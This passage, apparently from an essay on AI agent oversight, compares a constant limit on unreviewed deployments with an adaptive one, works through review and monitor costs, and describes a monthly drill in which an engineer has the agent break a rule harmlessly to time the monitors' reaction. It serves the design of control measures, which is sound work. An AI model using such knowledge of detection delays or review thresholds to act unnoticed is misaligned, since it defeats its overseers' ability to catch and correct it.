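Those four weeks were unusually eventful, which favors the constant limit. Over 60 quiet working days, the adaptive policy would start at zero unreviewed deployments a day, reach 30 a day after three weeks and allow 1,590 in total, compared with 600 under the constant limit. The company would save 990 more reviews, but the extra deployments would lead to about 0.2 more incidents, which would cost this company as much as about 300 reviews. If the monitor costs as much as eight reviews a day, or 480 over the period,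 the adaptive policy comes out ahead by about 210 reviews, or three to four a day. The advantage would be larger if the company wanted the monitor anyway.

With a new model every month, the adaptive policy loses its advantage. The agent would spend four days at zero and 15 more climbing to 30, so it would be at the ceiling for only about three of the month's 21 working days. The policy would allow 300 unreviewed deployments instead of 210, but the monitor would cost more than skipping those 90 extra reviews would save. A company in this position should keep a constant limit, or find a faster way to carry evidence over from one model to the next, as Shajari proposes.

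A fixed rule is also better for small teams that have nobody to investigate flags, and for actions the agent takes so rarely that a moving limit would save hardly any work. Above all, it is better where harm can happen before anyone notices. The monthly drill can identify these cases. An engineer has the agent break a rule harmlessly, without warning the people who monitor it, and measures how long they take to react. If the agent could have done serious damage in that time, the company should put that kind of action under a fixed limit until detection improves.
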